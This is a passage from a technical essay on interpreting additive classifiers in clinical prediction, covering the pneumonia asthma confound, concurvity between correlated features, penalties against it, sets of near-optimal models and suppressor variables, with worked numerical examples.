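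For a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10.9%, a contribution of −0.22 lowers it to 8.9%. This does not mean that asthma protects anyone or that patients with asthma need less care.

### Why the data cannot separate asthma from its treatment

Suppose, to simplify, that every patient with asthma went to intensive care and nobody else did. The model has no feature for intensive care, so the asthma column has to hold both effects:

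$$-0.22 = \beta_{\text{asthma}} + \ln(\text{OR}_{\text{care}})$$

Here $\beta_{\text{asthma}}$ is the effect of asthma under ordinary care, and $\text{OR}_{\text{care}}$ is the factor by which intensive care multiplies the odds of death. If intensive care halves the odds, $\log \text{OR}_{\text{care}}$ is −0.69 and $\beta_{\text{asthma}}$ is +0.47. The patient with a predicted risk of 8.9% would then have a risk of about 16% under ordinary care. If intensive care lowers the odds by only 10%, $\beta_{\text{asthma}}$ is −0.12 and asthma would be protective even under ordinary care. The records contain no asthma patients who went without intensive care, so both versions fit them equally well, and choosing between the two takes medical knowledge.

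Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expect a retrained model to show asthma raising the risk. This could work only if some asthma patients had not seen a specialist and some other patients had. Otherwise the new feature would duplicate the asthma feature.

Whether the model needs fixing depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

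### Editing the term

The asthma term is easy to fix in an additive classifier. Caruana and colleagues propose setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chest pain and chronic lung disease lower the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The reason is probably the same as for asthma, and they recommend investigating both terms and probably editing them.

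*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits by hand. The researchers used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma and called this conservative, since the contribution should arguably be positive. The age curve drops sharply after age 100, so they also gave the oldest patients the same score as slightly younger ones. This affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000 and changed two correct predictions into false alarms. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

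Accuracy on old records is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right. The asthma patients in the test data also went to intensive care and survived, so removing the asthma term should make the model slightly less accurate on that data, even if it makes admission decisions safer.

The tool's researchers also had seven data scientists try it on a loan model, who disagreed about when to edit a model. One thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern than to edit it. Another worried that people could add whatever relationship they liked.

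Setting the asthma term to zero doesn't change the other curves, although the model fitted them together with it. Another of the 46 features counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Asthma therefore affects a patient's logit twice, through the −0.22 in the asthma column and through whatever one more disease adds in the count column. The count curve is lowest at zero diseases and rises slowly from one to three. The model's total reduction for asthma is therefore somewhat smaller than the asthma column alone suggests. With the asthma term set to zero, asthma slightly raises the predicted risk of a patient who has no other disease.

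Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and refitting the model changes the remaining curves. If the asthma feature were deleted, the low death rate of asthma patients would still be in the data, and features that go with asthma, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, could absorb part of its effect. The lower predicted risk would then be harder to spot, and it would also apply to patients who have those features but not asthma.

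### Sorting the terms for one patient

The readmission task was far larger: Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each and tested on 100,823 more. The model predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, which 8.91% of patients did. It has 4,456 terms, including pair terms. That is too many to print, so the paper shows three patients and the six terms that raise each one's risk the most.

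| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 93.3% | 92.6% | 8.7% |
| Largest term | 40 inpatient visits ever: 0.314 | prednisone: 0.333 | endometrial cancer: 0.070 |
| Second | 19 in the last 12 months: 0.302 | etoposide: 0.314 | abdominal tumour: 0.030 |
| Third | 10 in the last 6 months: 0.278 | mesna: 0.254 | clonazepam: 0.025 |
| Fourth | 4 in the last 3 months: 0.214 | doxorubicin: 0.245 | blood test (haematocrit): 0.025 |
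| Fifth | amoxicillin: 0.199 | dexamethasone: 0.210 | precancerous breast lesion: 0.024 |
| Sixth | verapamil: 0.187 | ondansetron: 0.183 | outpatient visits: 0.022 |
| Sum of the six | 1.49 | 1.54 | 0.20 |

Patient 1's list shows constant hospital stays and drugs that suggest an infection and heart disease. Patient 2's list shows mostly cancer drugs, which suggests aggressive chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model does not represent these causes and that an expert has to infer them.

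Caruana and colleagues write that Patient 2's six terms triple the odds of readmission, but the terms sum to 1.54, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7 ($e^{1.54}$). The six terms cover less than a third of the 4.86-unit gap between a risk of 8.91% (a logit of −2.32) and this patient's 92.6% (a logit of 2.53). The other 3.3 units come from the remaining 4,450 terms, though Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient.

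A list of risk-raising terms also leaves out everything that lowers the risk. Patient 3's six listed terms add 0.20, yet the predicted risk is slightly below average, so the unlisted terms must subtract about 0.22. In the pneumonia model, asthma could never appear in such a list because it lowers the predicted risk. Sorting the terms by absolute size would fix this.

The readmission model has a similar pattern. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and see a doctor once or twice a week. Their low score partly reflects that care, so a hospital that cut back their visits because of the score would be making the same mistake as one that sent asthma patients home.

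### What a cohort average hides

The asthma term is also easy to miss in a summary of the whole cohort, because few patients have asthma. The 2015 paper does not give the share, but Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues found asthma in 139 of 4,079 pneumonia patients, or 3.4%, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*. If the share was similar here, about 480 of the 14,199 patients had asthma. With a contribution of −0.22 for them and 0 for everyone else, the cohort average is

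$$0.034 \times (-0.22) \approx -0.008$$

After centring, asthma's average contribution is exactly zero. The measures used to rank features also give asthma low scores, with a mean absolute contribution of about 0.015 and a variance of 0.0016. A yes-or-no feature with half asthma's effect, present in half of the patients, would score 0.056 and 0.0031, ranking above asthma on both.

The average over the asthma patients alone is −0.22, which is hard to miss, but someone has to think of checking that group. Caruana and colleagues suggest several other measures, one of which ranks features by the largest absolute contribution they make for any patient. Asthma then scores 0.22, compared with 0.35 for age. However, this measure can overrate a feature whose curve has an extreme value only because it overfitted a handful of patients.

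### Looking at every curve

For the pneumonia model, a doctor can look at the curves themselves instead of relying on averages. The model has 56 terms, including the pair terms, and a doctor who goes through them will see that the asthma bar points the wrong way. Caruana and colleagues found the chest pain and lung disease terms this way.

Reading every term works less well for the readmission model, which has 4,456 of them. At one minute each, that would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't examine so many terms carefully and recommend sorting them by importance. But most importance measures rank rare features near the bottom, where a reader is least likely to get to them.

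Lengerich and colleagues use software to test each curve for sudden jumps and for humps where the risk rises and then falls. Both can be signs that doctors start a treatment at a fixed threshold. The researchers applied the method to three generations of intensive care data from one Boston hospital. In the newest, the risk of death is highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, and falls sharply at severe levels. The use of continuous dialysis rises steeply at 3 and 6 mg/dL, which fits the idea that treatment lowers the risk of the sickest patients. This drop in risk is larger than in the previous generation of data, probably because treatment had improved, so better care can make a model more misleading about who needs it.

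These tests would not find the asthma term, however. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve is a single jump between two values and cannot have a hump. The only sign of trouble is the direction of the jump, and judging that takes medical knowledge.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time, because the whole model was too long for it to process at once. GPT-4's answer described the drop in risk at very high creatinine levels as counterintuitive and suggested that such patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful.

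A larger test suggests that the main drawback of this approach is false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its direction reversed. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. The models had only 25 features, and the patient groups with planted flaws made up 6% to 13% of the cohort, so the study does not show how well this approach works for a feature as rare as asthma among thousands of others.

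Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected relationships held in patients who joined the trial later. That is a good way to rule out chance findings, but it would not have revealed the problem with the asthma term. As long as hospitals kept sending asthma patients to intensive care, new data would also have shown that they were less likely to die.

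## Correlated features: one prediction, many ways to split it

In the pneumonia model, the records determined the asthma contribution, about −0.22, even though a doctor might misinterpret it. But when two features carry nearly the same information, the records determine only the sum of their contributions. Many pairs of curves then give the same predictions, and which pair appears in the contribution matrix depends on the training method.

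### A feature recorded twice

Suppose a database mistakenly stores the same blood test in two columns, so both equal $x$ for every patient. The logit rises by 1 for each unit of $x$. The table shows three ways an additive classifier can split this effect between the columns, in a cohort where $x$ has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.

| Split | Contributions | Patient with $x = 3$ | Column means | Column variances |
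|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $x$ and 0 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Even | $0.5x$ and $0.5x$ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Opposing | $3x$ and $-2x$ | 9 and −6 | 6 and −4 | 9 and 4 |

All three models give every patient the same logit, so they have the same AUC and we cannot use outcome data to choose between them. Someone who ranks features by column variance would conclude from the single split that the second column is useless, but from the opposing split that both columns matter a great deal and pull in opposite directions. The variance of the logit is 1 in every case. In the opposing split, the column variances are 9 and 4, and the negative covariance between the columns reduces their sum by 12.

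Centring doesn't help, because the splits differ in their slopes and not just by a constant. The contributions for the patient with $x = 3$ deviate from the cohort means by 1 and 0, by 0.5 and 0.5, or by 3 and −2. The choice of split also changes the search for similar patients that Almodóvar and colleagues propose. Two patients whose test results differ by 1 are 1.00, 0.71 or 3.61 apart, so the split affects how much the duplicated test counts relative to the other features.

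Interventional SHAP values equal the centred contributions, so they have the same problem. Observational SHAP gives each column half of the effect however the model splits it, even if the model ignores one column.

Training usually favors some of these splits over others. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients is 1 for the single split, 0.5 for the even one and 13 for the opposing one, so it produces the even split. A penalty on absolute values, like the LASSO that Pigot and colleagues used, is 1 for both the single and even splits and 5 for the opposing one, so it rules out the opposing split but doesn't favor either of the other two.

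### Concurvity

The general name for this problem is concurvity. Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it for a set of features and a class of allowed curves. Perfect concurvity exists if there are allowed curves $g_1,\dots,g_M$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, such that for every patient $i$

$$c_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(x_{ij}) = 0$$

Constant curves always satisfy this, and centring removes the ambiguity they cause. If curves that vary also satisfy it, the ambiguity remains after centring. We can add any multiple $t$ of them to a fitted model, replacing each $f_j$ by $f_j + t\,g_j$ and the intercept by $\alpha + t\,c_0$, without changing any logit. For the duplicated blood test, $g_1(x) = x$ and $g_2(x) = -x$. With $t = 2$ the single split becomes the opposing one, and with $t = -0.5$ it becomes the even one.

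When the curves are straight lines, this is the familiar problem of multicollinearity, in which one feature is a weighted sum of others. Flexible curves create more opportunities for it. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so

$$\ln(\text{BMI}) - \ln(\text{weight}) + 2\ln(\text{height}) = 0$$

A logistic regression can use all three features without exact collinearity, because the relationship between them is not linear. An additive classifier with flexible curves can learn the features' logarithms, which are linearly related, so it has perfect concurvity.

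Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties cause almost as much trouble. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the damage. They study models that add the effect of an image to the effect of covariates such as age, but the argument works for any two features. Let $\rho$ be the highest correlation that any function of one feature can have with any function of the other. Suppose the fitted curves, after centring, miss the true ones by errors with standard deviations $A$ and $B$. The variance of the resulting error in the logit is then at least

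$$A^2 + B^2 - 2\rho AB \;\ge\; (1-\rho^2)\,A^2$$

The right-hand side is what remains when $B = \rho A$, which makes the two errors cancel as much as possible. The error in one curve can therefore be up to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as the model's logit error. The table shows this worst case for a model with a root-mean-square logit error of 0.1.

| $\rho$ | Largest possible error in one curve | Largest possible error in the sum of both |
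|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.10 |

The sum of the two columns stays well determined throughout, which is why some researchers add up correlated columns before they interpret them.

More data shrinks the logit error, so the curves eventually stabilize unless $\rho$ is exactly 1. In simulations with artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that the estimated image effect approached the true one more slowly as the correlation between image and covariate increased, and never reached it when the image encoded the covariate perfectly.

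They also distinguish concurvity in the population from concurvity that exists only in a sample. If every patient has a different value of a feature, a sufficiently flexible neural network can assign any contribution to each training patient. Two such networks for different features can then produce the same contributions on the training data, even when the features are independent. More data or smoother curves can remove this sample-only concurvity, which is one reason the problem is worse for neural additive models than for splines.

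Deleting one of two identical columns and refitting settles the matter, since the remaining column gets $x$ whichever split the model had before. Deleting one of two merely correlated features moves part of its effect elsewhere. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that, in a model fitted by least squares, the curve that remains becomes

$$f_1(x_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[f_2(x_2) \mid x_1\big]$$

The second part is the portion of the deleted feature's effect that the remaining feature can predict. Economists call it omitted variable bias. Because of it, deleting the asthma feature from the pneumonia model could have hidden asthma's effect in other features' curves.

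### When the correlation breaks

The three splits of the blood test give the same predictions on the data that produced them, but different predictions whenever the two columns differ. Suppose the intercept is −2 and a patient has $x = 2$, so every version gives a risk of 50%. If a second hospital adopts the model and its software fills the missing duplicate column with 0, the single split still gives 50%, but the even split gives 27% and the opposing split gives 98%.

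If the two columns became independent but each kept its variance of 1, the variance of the logit would be 1 for the single split, 0.5 for the even split and 13 for the opposing split. Testing on patients from the original hospital would not reveal these differences, because the columns agree for them too.

Pfeuffer and colleagues deliberately produced a break of this kind. They trained networks to detect heavy drinking from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and resampled the scans so that age predicted drinking in the training data but not in the test data. A network given only the scans had an AUC of about 0.62 on the test data, compared with about 0.70 when trained on scans without the link to age. It had picked up age from the images and used it as a sign of drinking. Giving age its own additive term recovered most of the lost AUC, but only when they fitted that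 term on scans not used to train the rest of the network. Training everything together with age as an extra input did not separate the two effects.

Terms for pairs of features have the same weakness. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, studies time-series models in which one variable changes the effect of another. The paper finds that when inputs are dependent, different sets of interaction terms can agree on the observed data and differ elsewhere.

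### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues proposed to prevent concurvity during training by penalising correlation between columns of the contribution matrix. Their penalty is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of features:

$$R = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \Big|\operatorname{Corr}\big(f_j(x_j),\, f_k(x_k)\big)\Big|$$

Training then minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed from a finished contribution matrix. In the three-patient example from the first section, the smoking and age columns have a correlation of 0.87, so $R$ is 0.87.

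This is because uncorrelated columns cannot cancel. If several centred columns sum to zero for every patient, that sum has zero covariance with each column. When the columns are uncorrelated, this covariance equals the column's own variance, so each column must be constant.

The researchers first tested the penalty on simulated data in which the outcome was $Y = X_1$ and a second feature $X_2$ had no effect of its own. They set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.9 or 1. At each correlation, they trained neural additive models from 40 random starting points, with and without the penalty.

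- With independent features, the models gave the whole effect to $X_1$ whether or not they used the penalty.
- With identical features, the models without the penalty used both. With the penalty, each model picked one of the two, and neither was favoured.
- With a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models picked $X_1$ more often than $X_2$.

Another test used two features that were dependent but uncorrelated. $X_1$ followed a normal distribution around zero, $X_2$ was its absolute value, and the outcome was $Y = X_2$. A curve for $X_1$ can learn the absolute value and duplicate $X_2$. The contributions of the two features had a correlation of 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it.

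The figure of 0.92 overstates the problem. Judging by the plot's axes, the contributions of $X_1$ in the unpenalised model spanned less than 0.002, while those of $X_2$ spanned more than 1. The model had already given almost all of the effect to the right feature. Correlation ignores the size of the contributions, so the penalty is as severe for a negligible column as for a large one.

In a third test, a model split a time series into a daily and a weekly pattern. When both patterns could take complicated shapes, they contained large wiggles that cancelled each other, and their correlation was −0.64. The opposing split therefore appeared even though no column was duplicated. The penalty brought the correlation close to zero and barely changed the error.

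Siems and colleagues then used six real datasets with 506 to 48,842 records, two on house prices, one on incomes and three on seriously ill hospital patients. For each dataset, they tried 50 penalty strengths from ten starting points. Moderate penalties lowered $R$ with little loss of accuracy, though on the income data the contributions were already almost uncorrelated.

The most detailed example is house prices in California, where each record describes a district. With 60 starting points, the penalty raised the typical error on test data from about \$58,000 to about \$64,000, which I wouldn't call negligible for a model that is also meant to predict. But it made the curves much more consistent. The contributions of a district's population and its number of households, which largely cancelled each other without the penalty, were both small with it. The curve for median income, which depends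 little on the other features, hardly changed.

(Opposing contributions are not always an artefact. If a near-copy of a feature shares its measurement noise, subtracting it improves the prediction, and the near-copy is then a suppressor variable.)

The importance of each feature, measured by mean absolute contribution, also varied less from one starting point to the next. For strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances split into two clusters, with some models relying on one feature of the pair and some on the other.

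A low $R$ is weak evidence that a model is free of the problem, because $R$ averages over all pairs. A model with 57 features has 1,596 pairs, so if one feature exactly duplicates another and all the other contributions are uncorrelated, $R$ is only 0.0006. The largest correlation between two columns would be a better warning.

### Objections to the penalty

Zhang and colleagues argue that a penalty can make the result stable without making it informative. When two features are identical, the penalised model relies on one of them, chosen arbitrarily. A reader who sees a large curve for one feature and a flat curve for the other would naturally conclude that only the first matters.

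They also object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. In their example, the outcome was

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

and the features had a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the correlation between the two fitted curves fell, but the curves stayed dependent in a nonlinear way. They suggest penalising a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. The example is a hard one for any additive model, since the minimum of two features is an interaction and there are no true curves to recover.

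The duplicated blood test shows the same weakness without an interaction. Let $x$ now be normally distributed around zero, and let the true logit contain $x + x^2$. A model can give $x$ to the first column and $x^2$ to the second, or the other way round. In both versions the contributions are uncorrelated and the penalty is zero. A reader would think one test has a straight-line effect and the other a U-shaped one, although both columns hold the same test.

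Pfeuffer and colleagues also point out that if two correlated features both affect the outcome, their true contributions are usually correlated too, so a method that forces the correlation to zero must get the curves wrong. For example, suppose the true logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and the features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both contributions are straight lines, making them shallower doesn't change their correlation, so a strong penalty can only remove it by making one of them flat. The best remaining model is roughly $1.9x_1$, which hides the effect of $x_2$. More generally, decorrelation removes the part of a feature's effect that the other features can predict. The result may be what someone wants in a fairness audit, but it isn't the feature's effect with the others held fixed.

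Then there is the question of which features to keep. Zhang and colleagues used a simulation with seven features in which the outcome is

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

Here $X_5$ is $X_3^2$ plus a little noise, so $X_3^6$ can replace $X_5^3$. Neural additive models were fitted five times to each of three sets of features.

| Features in the model | Test error (root mean square) |
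|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| $X_1$, $X_5$, $X_6$ (the direct causes) | 0.528 |
| $X_1$, $X_3$, $X_6$ | 0.539 |

The last two differ by about one standard deviation between runs. They would differ only slightly even with unlimited data. The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model can have an error below 0.500, and replacing $X_5$ with $X_3$ raises that minimum only to about 0.502.

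Siems and colleagues had run the same simulation from 20 starting points. Their penalty reduced $R$ from 0.22 to 0.03 and ranked the three direct causes as most important, which the unpenalised models did not. A LASSO-style penalty also ranked these three highest, but it left $R$ at 0.21. Both penalised versions explained slightly less of the variance in the outcome (about 79%, against 81% without a penalty). The penalty can help to find the right features here because the data contain a small difference between $X_5$ and $X_3$, but it can't help when the data contain no such difference.

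Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remedy should depend on the purpose. One stable model may be enough for a bank that automates its decisions, but a researcher who wants to learn about a disease should look at several good models and needs subject knowledge to choose between them.

### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

The duplicated test suggests that different training methods will split the same effect differently. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* on ten classification datasets with 457 to 284,807 records, including the pneumonia data. (GAMs are generalized additive models, the family that includes additive classifiers.) They trained nine kinds of additive classifier, five times each on random splits of the data.

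On COMPAS, the data on reoffending, three of these models had almost the same AUC, between 0.742 and 0.745. The splines showed a strong effect of race, but a version of the Explainable Boosting Machine that updates the most useful feature at each step showed almost none. In the splines, risk also rose strongly with the length of a defendant's jail stay, while the fused lasso, a method that favours flat steps, showed no effect.

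The standard Explainable Boosting Machine takes the features in turn and improves each curve a little, so correlated features share an effect, much as in the even split. The version that picks the most useful feature at each step tends towards the single split. Chang and colleagues measure how widely a model spreads its effects across features with a score they call feature density. They start from the intercept alone and add back one curve at a time, always the one that reduces the error most. The more curves the model needs to recover its full accuracy, the higher its score.

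They also tested which method finds the right curves. The true curves are unknown for real data, so they kept the real features and simulated the outcomes from a known additive model, then compared each fitted curve with the true one. Each method did best on outcomes simulated from its own type of model, so they scored every method by its worst result across five types, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows averages for six of the methods, over all ten datasets for AUC and feature density and over six datasets for the worst-case score.

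| Method | AUC | Feature density | Worst-case match with true curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| The same, most useful feature first | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Boosted one-split trees (XGBoost) | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Fused lasso | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The five flexible methods have nearly the same AUC but differ widely in how well they recover the true curves. On the pneumonia features, splines scored 3.6 out of 100 and XGBoost 60.2, although their AUCs on the real outcomes were 0.852 and 0.850. The accuracy of splines was also the most likely to give a false impression of how good the curves were.

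Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models, partly for the scores above and partly because trees can represent sudden jumps, which often reveal a treatment threshold or a data error. They also prefer models that spread effects across many features, because these are more likely to show an effect of race or sex that a sparse model would hide in correlated features. On the COMPAS data, the sparse version's loss was 0.5% higher than the standard version's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants.

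That last comparison is based on 31 people, and the sparse version did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The income data provide somewhat stronger evidence. There, the sparse version's loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

I find the case for trees persuasive on jumps but less so on correlated features. The final ranking favors high feature density, which makes sense for someone looking for hidden bias. But density doesn't make the curves more correct, because splitting a contribution evenly between copies of the same test is no more accurate than assigning it all to one copy. Without that criterion, XGBoost ranks first, and the Explainable Boosting Machine is only just ahead of the fused lasso.

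### When different training methods agree

Di Cecco found much more agreement. He fitted additive models to the California house prices in four ways:

- a neural additive model,
- backfitting, the curve-by-curve refitting familiar from splines, with small neural networks as the curves,
- one shared network that evaluates each feature separately, with the other features held at their averages,
- boosted trees with one split each.

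For median income, the curves coincided over the whole range. For house age, latitude and longitude, they coincided wherever data were plentiful, including at several peaks in the two location curves, and differed mainly at extreme values that few districts have. He suggests that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one of them has not finished training.

The large variation that Siems and colleagues saw on the same dataset is probably due in part to their choice of features. They used each district's total rooms, total bedrooms, population and number of households, which all grow with the size of the district. Di Cecco used the average number of rooms, bedrooms and people per household, which removed most of the shared dependence on size before training. Rewriting features this way takes almost no effort and may reduce the variation in the curves more than a penalty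 does.

Average rooms and average bedrooms still had a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco himself warns against reading too much into the methods' agreement on these two features. The data determine the sum of their two curves well, but either curve can gain a component that the other loses. The methods may have agreed because they all favour smooth curves, and their agreement can't show whether the split came from that shared preference or from the data.

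The same experiments show that fitting each feature to the outcome separately and adding up the results works poorly. With the duplicated blood test, each copy would get the full effect $x$, and the sum would be $2x$. On the house prices, Di Cecco combined separately trained networks with fitted weights, some of which were strongly negative to subtract the overlap. The combined model had a mean squared error of 0.499, barely better than linear regression, while backfitting had 0.380. Among the methods that Chang and colleagues compared, the one that builds each curve separately from average outcomes had the lowest average AUC, 0.835.

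### Sets of near-optimal models

We can look for what all the good models have in common instead of trusting one. The models whose loss is close to the best form a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), these sets are large because of noise in the world, and a large set is likely to include simple models as well as complicated ones.

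For additive models fitted by least squares, the set has an exact shape. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show that the coefficients of all models within a given loss form an ellipsoid around the best one. With two features of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and coefficients that differ from the best by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the condition is

$$d_1^2 + 2\rho\,d_1 d_2 + d_2^2 \le \tau$$

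where $\tau$ is the extra loss we tolerate. The ellipse is longest in the direction where one coefficient rises and the other falls by the same amount. It is 4.4 times as long as it is wide at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 times at 0.99. With an exact duplicate it never ends, and the single, even and opposing splits all lie inside it.

Laberge and colleagues report only statements that hold for every model in the set. They applied this rule to the prices of 1,446 houses, after dropping one feature from each strongly correlated pair. For the cheapest house, which had no garage, the best model gave garage area a clearly negative contribution, but other models in the set gave it a positive one, so they make no statement about it. For one of the most expensive houses, which had a very large garage, every model gave garage area a positive contribution. A feature's contribution can therefore be reliable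 in one row of a contribution matrix and unreliable in another.

Classification has no such exact formula. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximate the set of good models, usually those within 1% of the best loss, by fitting the largest ellipsoid they can inside it. For each feature, they compute the smallest and largest importance that any model in the set gives it. On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose was the most important feature by both measures, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which model in the set is chosen.

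The set also helps users edit a model by hand. A user who dislikes a jump in a curve can request a different shape, and the method finds the closest model that still predicts about as well. When Zhong and colleagues requested a blood pressure curve without its jump, the closest such model still had a small jump.

They used the same approach to check a dip in the predicted risk of death in intensive care at a PF ratio of around 330. (The PF ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood.) Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward jump.

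Chang and colleagues had found a sharp drop at a PF ratio of 332 in data from the same source and explained it. Doctors seldom measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Many patients should therefore have this value. But the interval that Zhong and colleagues examined held only 0.012% of the records, or about three patients in a dataset as large as Chang and colleagues used. The interval with the unstable jump is probably next to 332 and does not contain it.

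The result also depends on how much extra loss we tolerate, and 1% is generous for a rare feature. The pneumonia cohort probably included about 480 patients with asthma, and if about 9% of them died, there were 43 deaths. Raising the model's asthma contribution by a full logit unit, from −0.22 to 0.78, would make it predict about 100 deaths in this group. The average loss over all patients would rise by only about 0.002, less than 1% of the loss I would expect from a model with this AUC and death rate. A 1% tolerance would thus include a model that is badly wrong about asthma patients, even though there are easily enough records to reject it.

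## An intensive care model that gives weight to uninformative features

Correlated features can leave the split of a logit undetermined, but even a fully determined split can mislead, because a good model may need a feature that has no link with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, a term that goes back to work by Paul Horst in 1941. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) looked for suppressor variables in a model that uses MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, to predict deaths.

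### Subtracting the noise

In the standard example, a model has to estimate a quantity $y$ from two measurements. The first is $x_1 = y + d$, where $d$ is a disturbance independent of $y$. The second is $x_2 = d$, the disturbance alone. The best score is

$$x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) discusses a similar pair of features and notes that $x_2$ alone predicts no better than chance. Yet the model cannot recover $y$ without it. Suppose $y$ has a variance of 1 and $d$ a variance of 4:

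| | Contribution | Variance | Covariance with $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | $x_1$ | 5 | 1 |
| Second measurement | $-x_2$ | 4 | 0 |
| Score | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by column variance gives the two features almost equal importance. For a case with $y = 1$ and $d = 3$, the contributions are 4 and −3, so $x_2$ looks like strong evidence for a low value of $y$.

The features have a correlation of 0.89, but either can change while the other stays fixed, so only one pair of centred curves gives this score. The split is therefore not arbitrary, and more data would not change the 5 and the 4.

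The second measurement doesn't have to capture the disturbance perfectly to receive weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the noise in $x_1$ has standard deviation $s_1$, and $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$ and correlation $c$ with the noise in $x_1$. The best linear model subtracts $c\,s_1/s_2$ times $x_2$, so the weight of the uninformative feature can be arbitrarily large if $s_2$ is small. A contribution matrix avoids this exaggeration because the variance of the $x_2$ column is $c^2 s_1^2$ whatever $s_2$ is, though that variance is still not zero.

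They also give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model then has to use age to judge whether a reading is high for a particular patient, so its age curve will slope even though age is unrelated to the disease.

### Breakfast before a glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have an example with a yes-or-no outcome. Patients come for a blood glucose test, but they ignore the doctor's request to skip breakfast. In the simulated data, 15% of them have diabetes ($Y = 1$), and glucose follows

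$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

Here $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes. Because all the noise is normally distributed, the best possible classifier is additive:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = -43.7 + 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C$$

A glucose reading of 130 gives a diabetes risk of about 21% after an average breakfast, 99% after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, and below 0.1% after one with 100 units. These predictions are correct, because a high reading after a small breakfast needs another explanation, and diabetes is the likely one. The negative contribution of breakfast is misleading only if it is taken to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

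The AUC of each version follows from the formulas:

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Breakfast only | 0.500 |
| Glucose only | 0.977 |
| Glucose and breakfast | 0.998 |
| Glucose and breakfast, after shuffling breakfast among patients | 0.949 |

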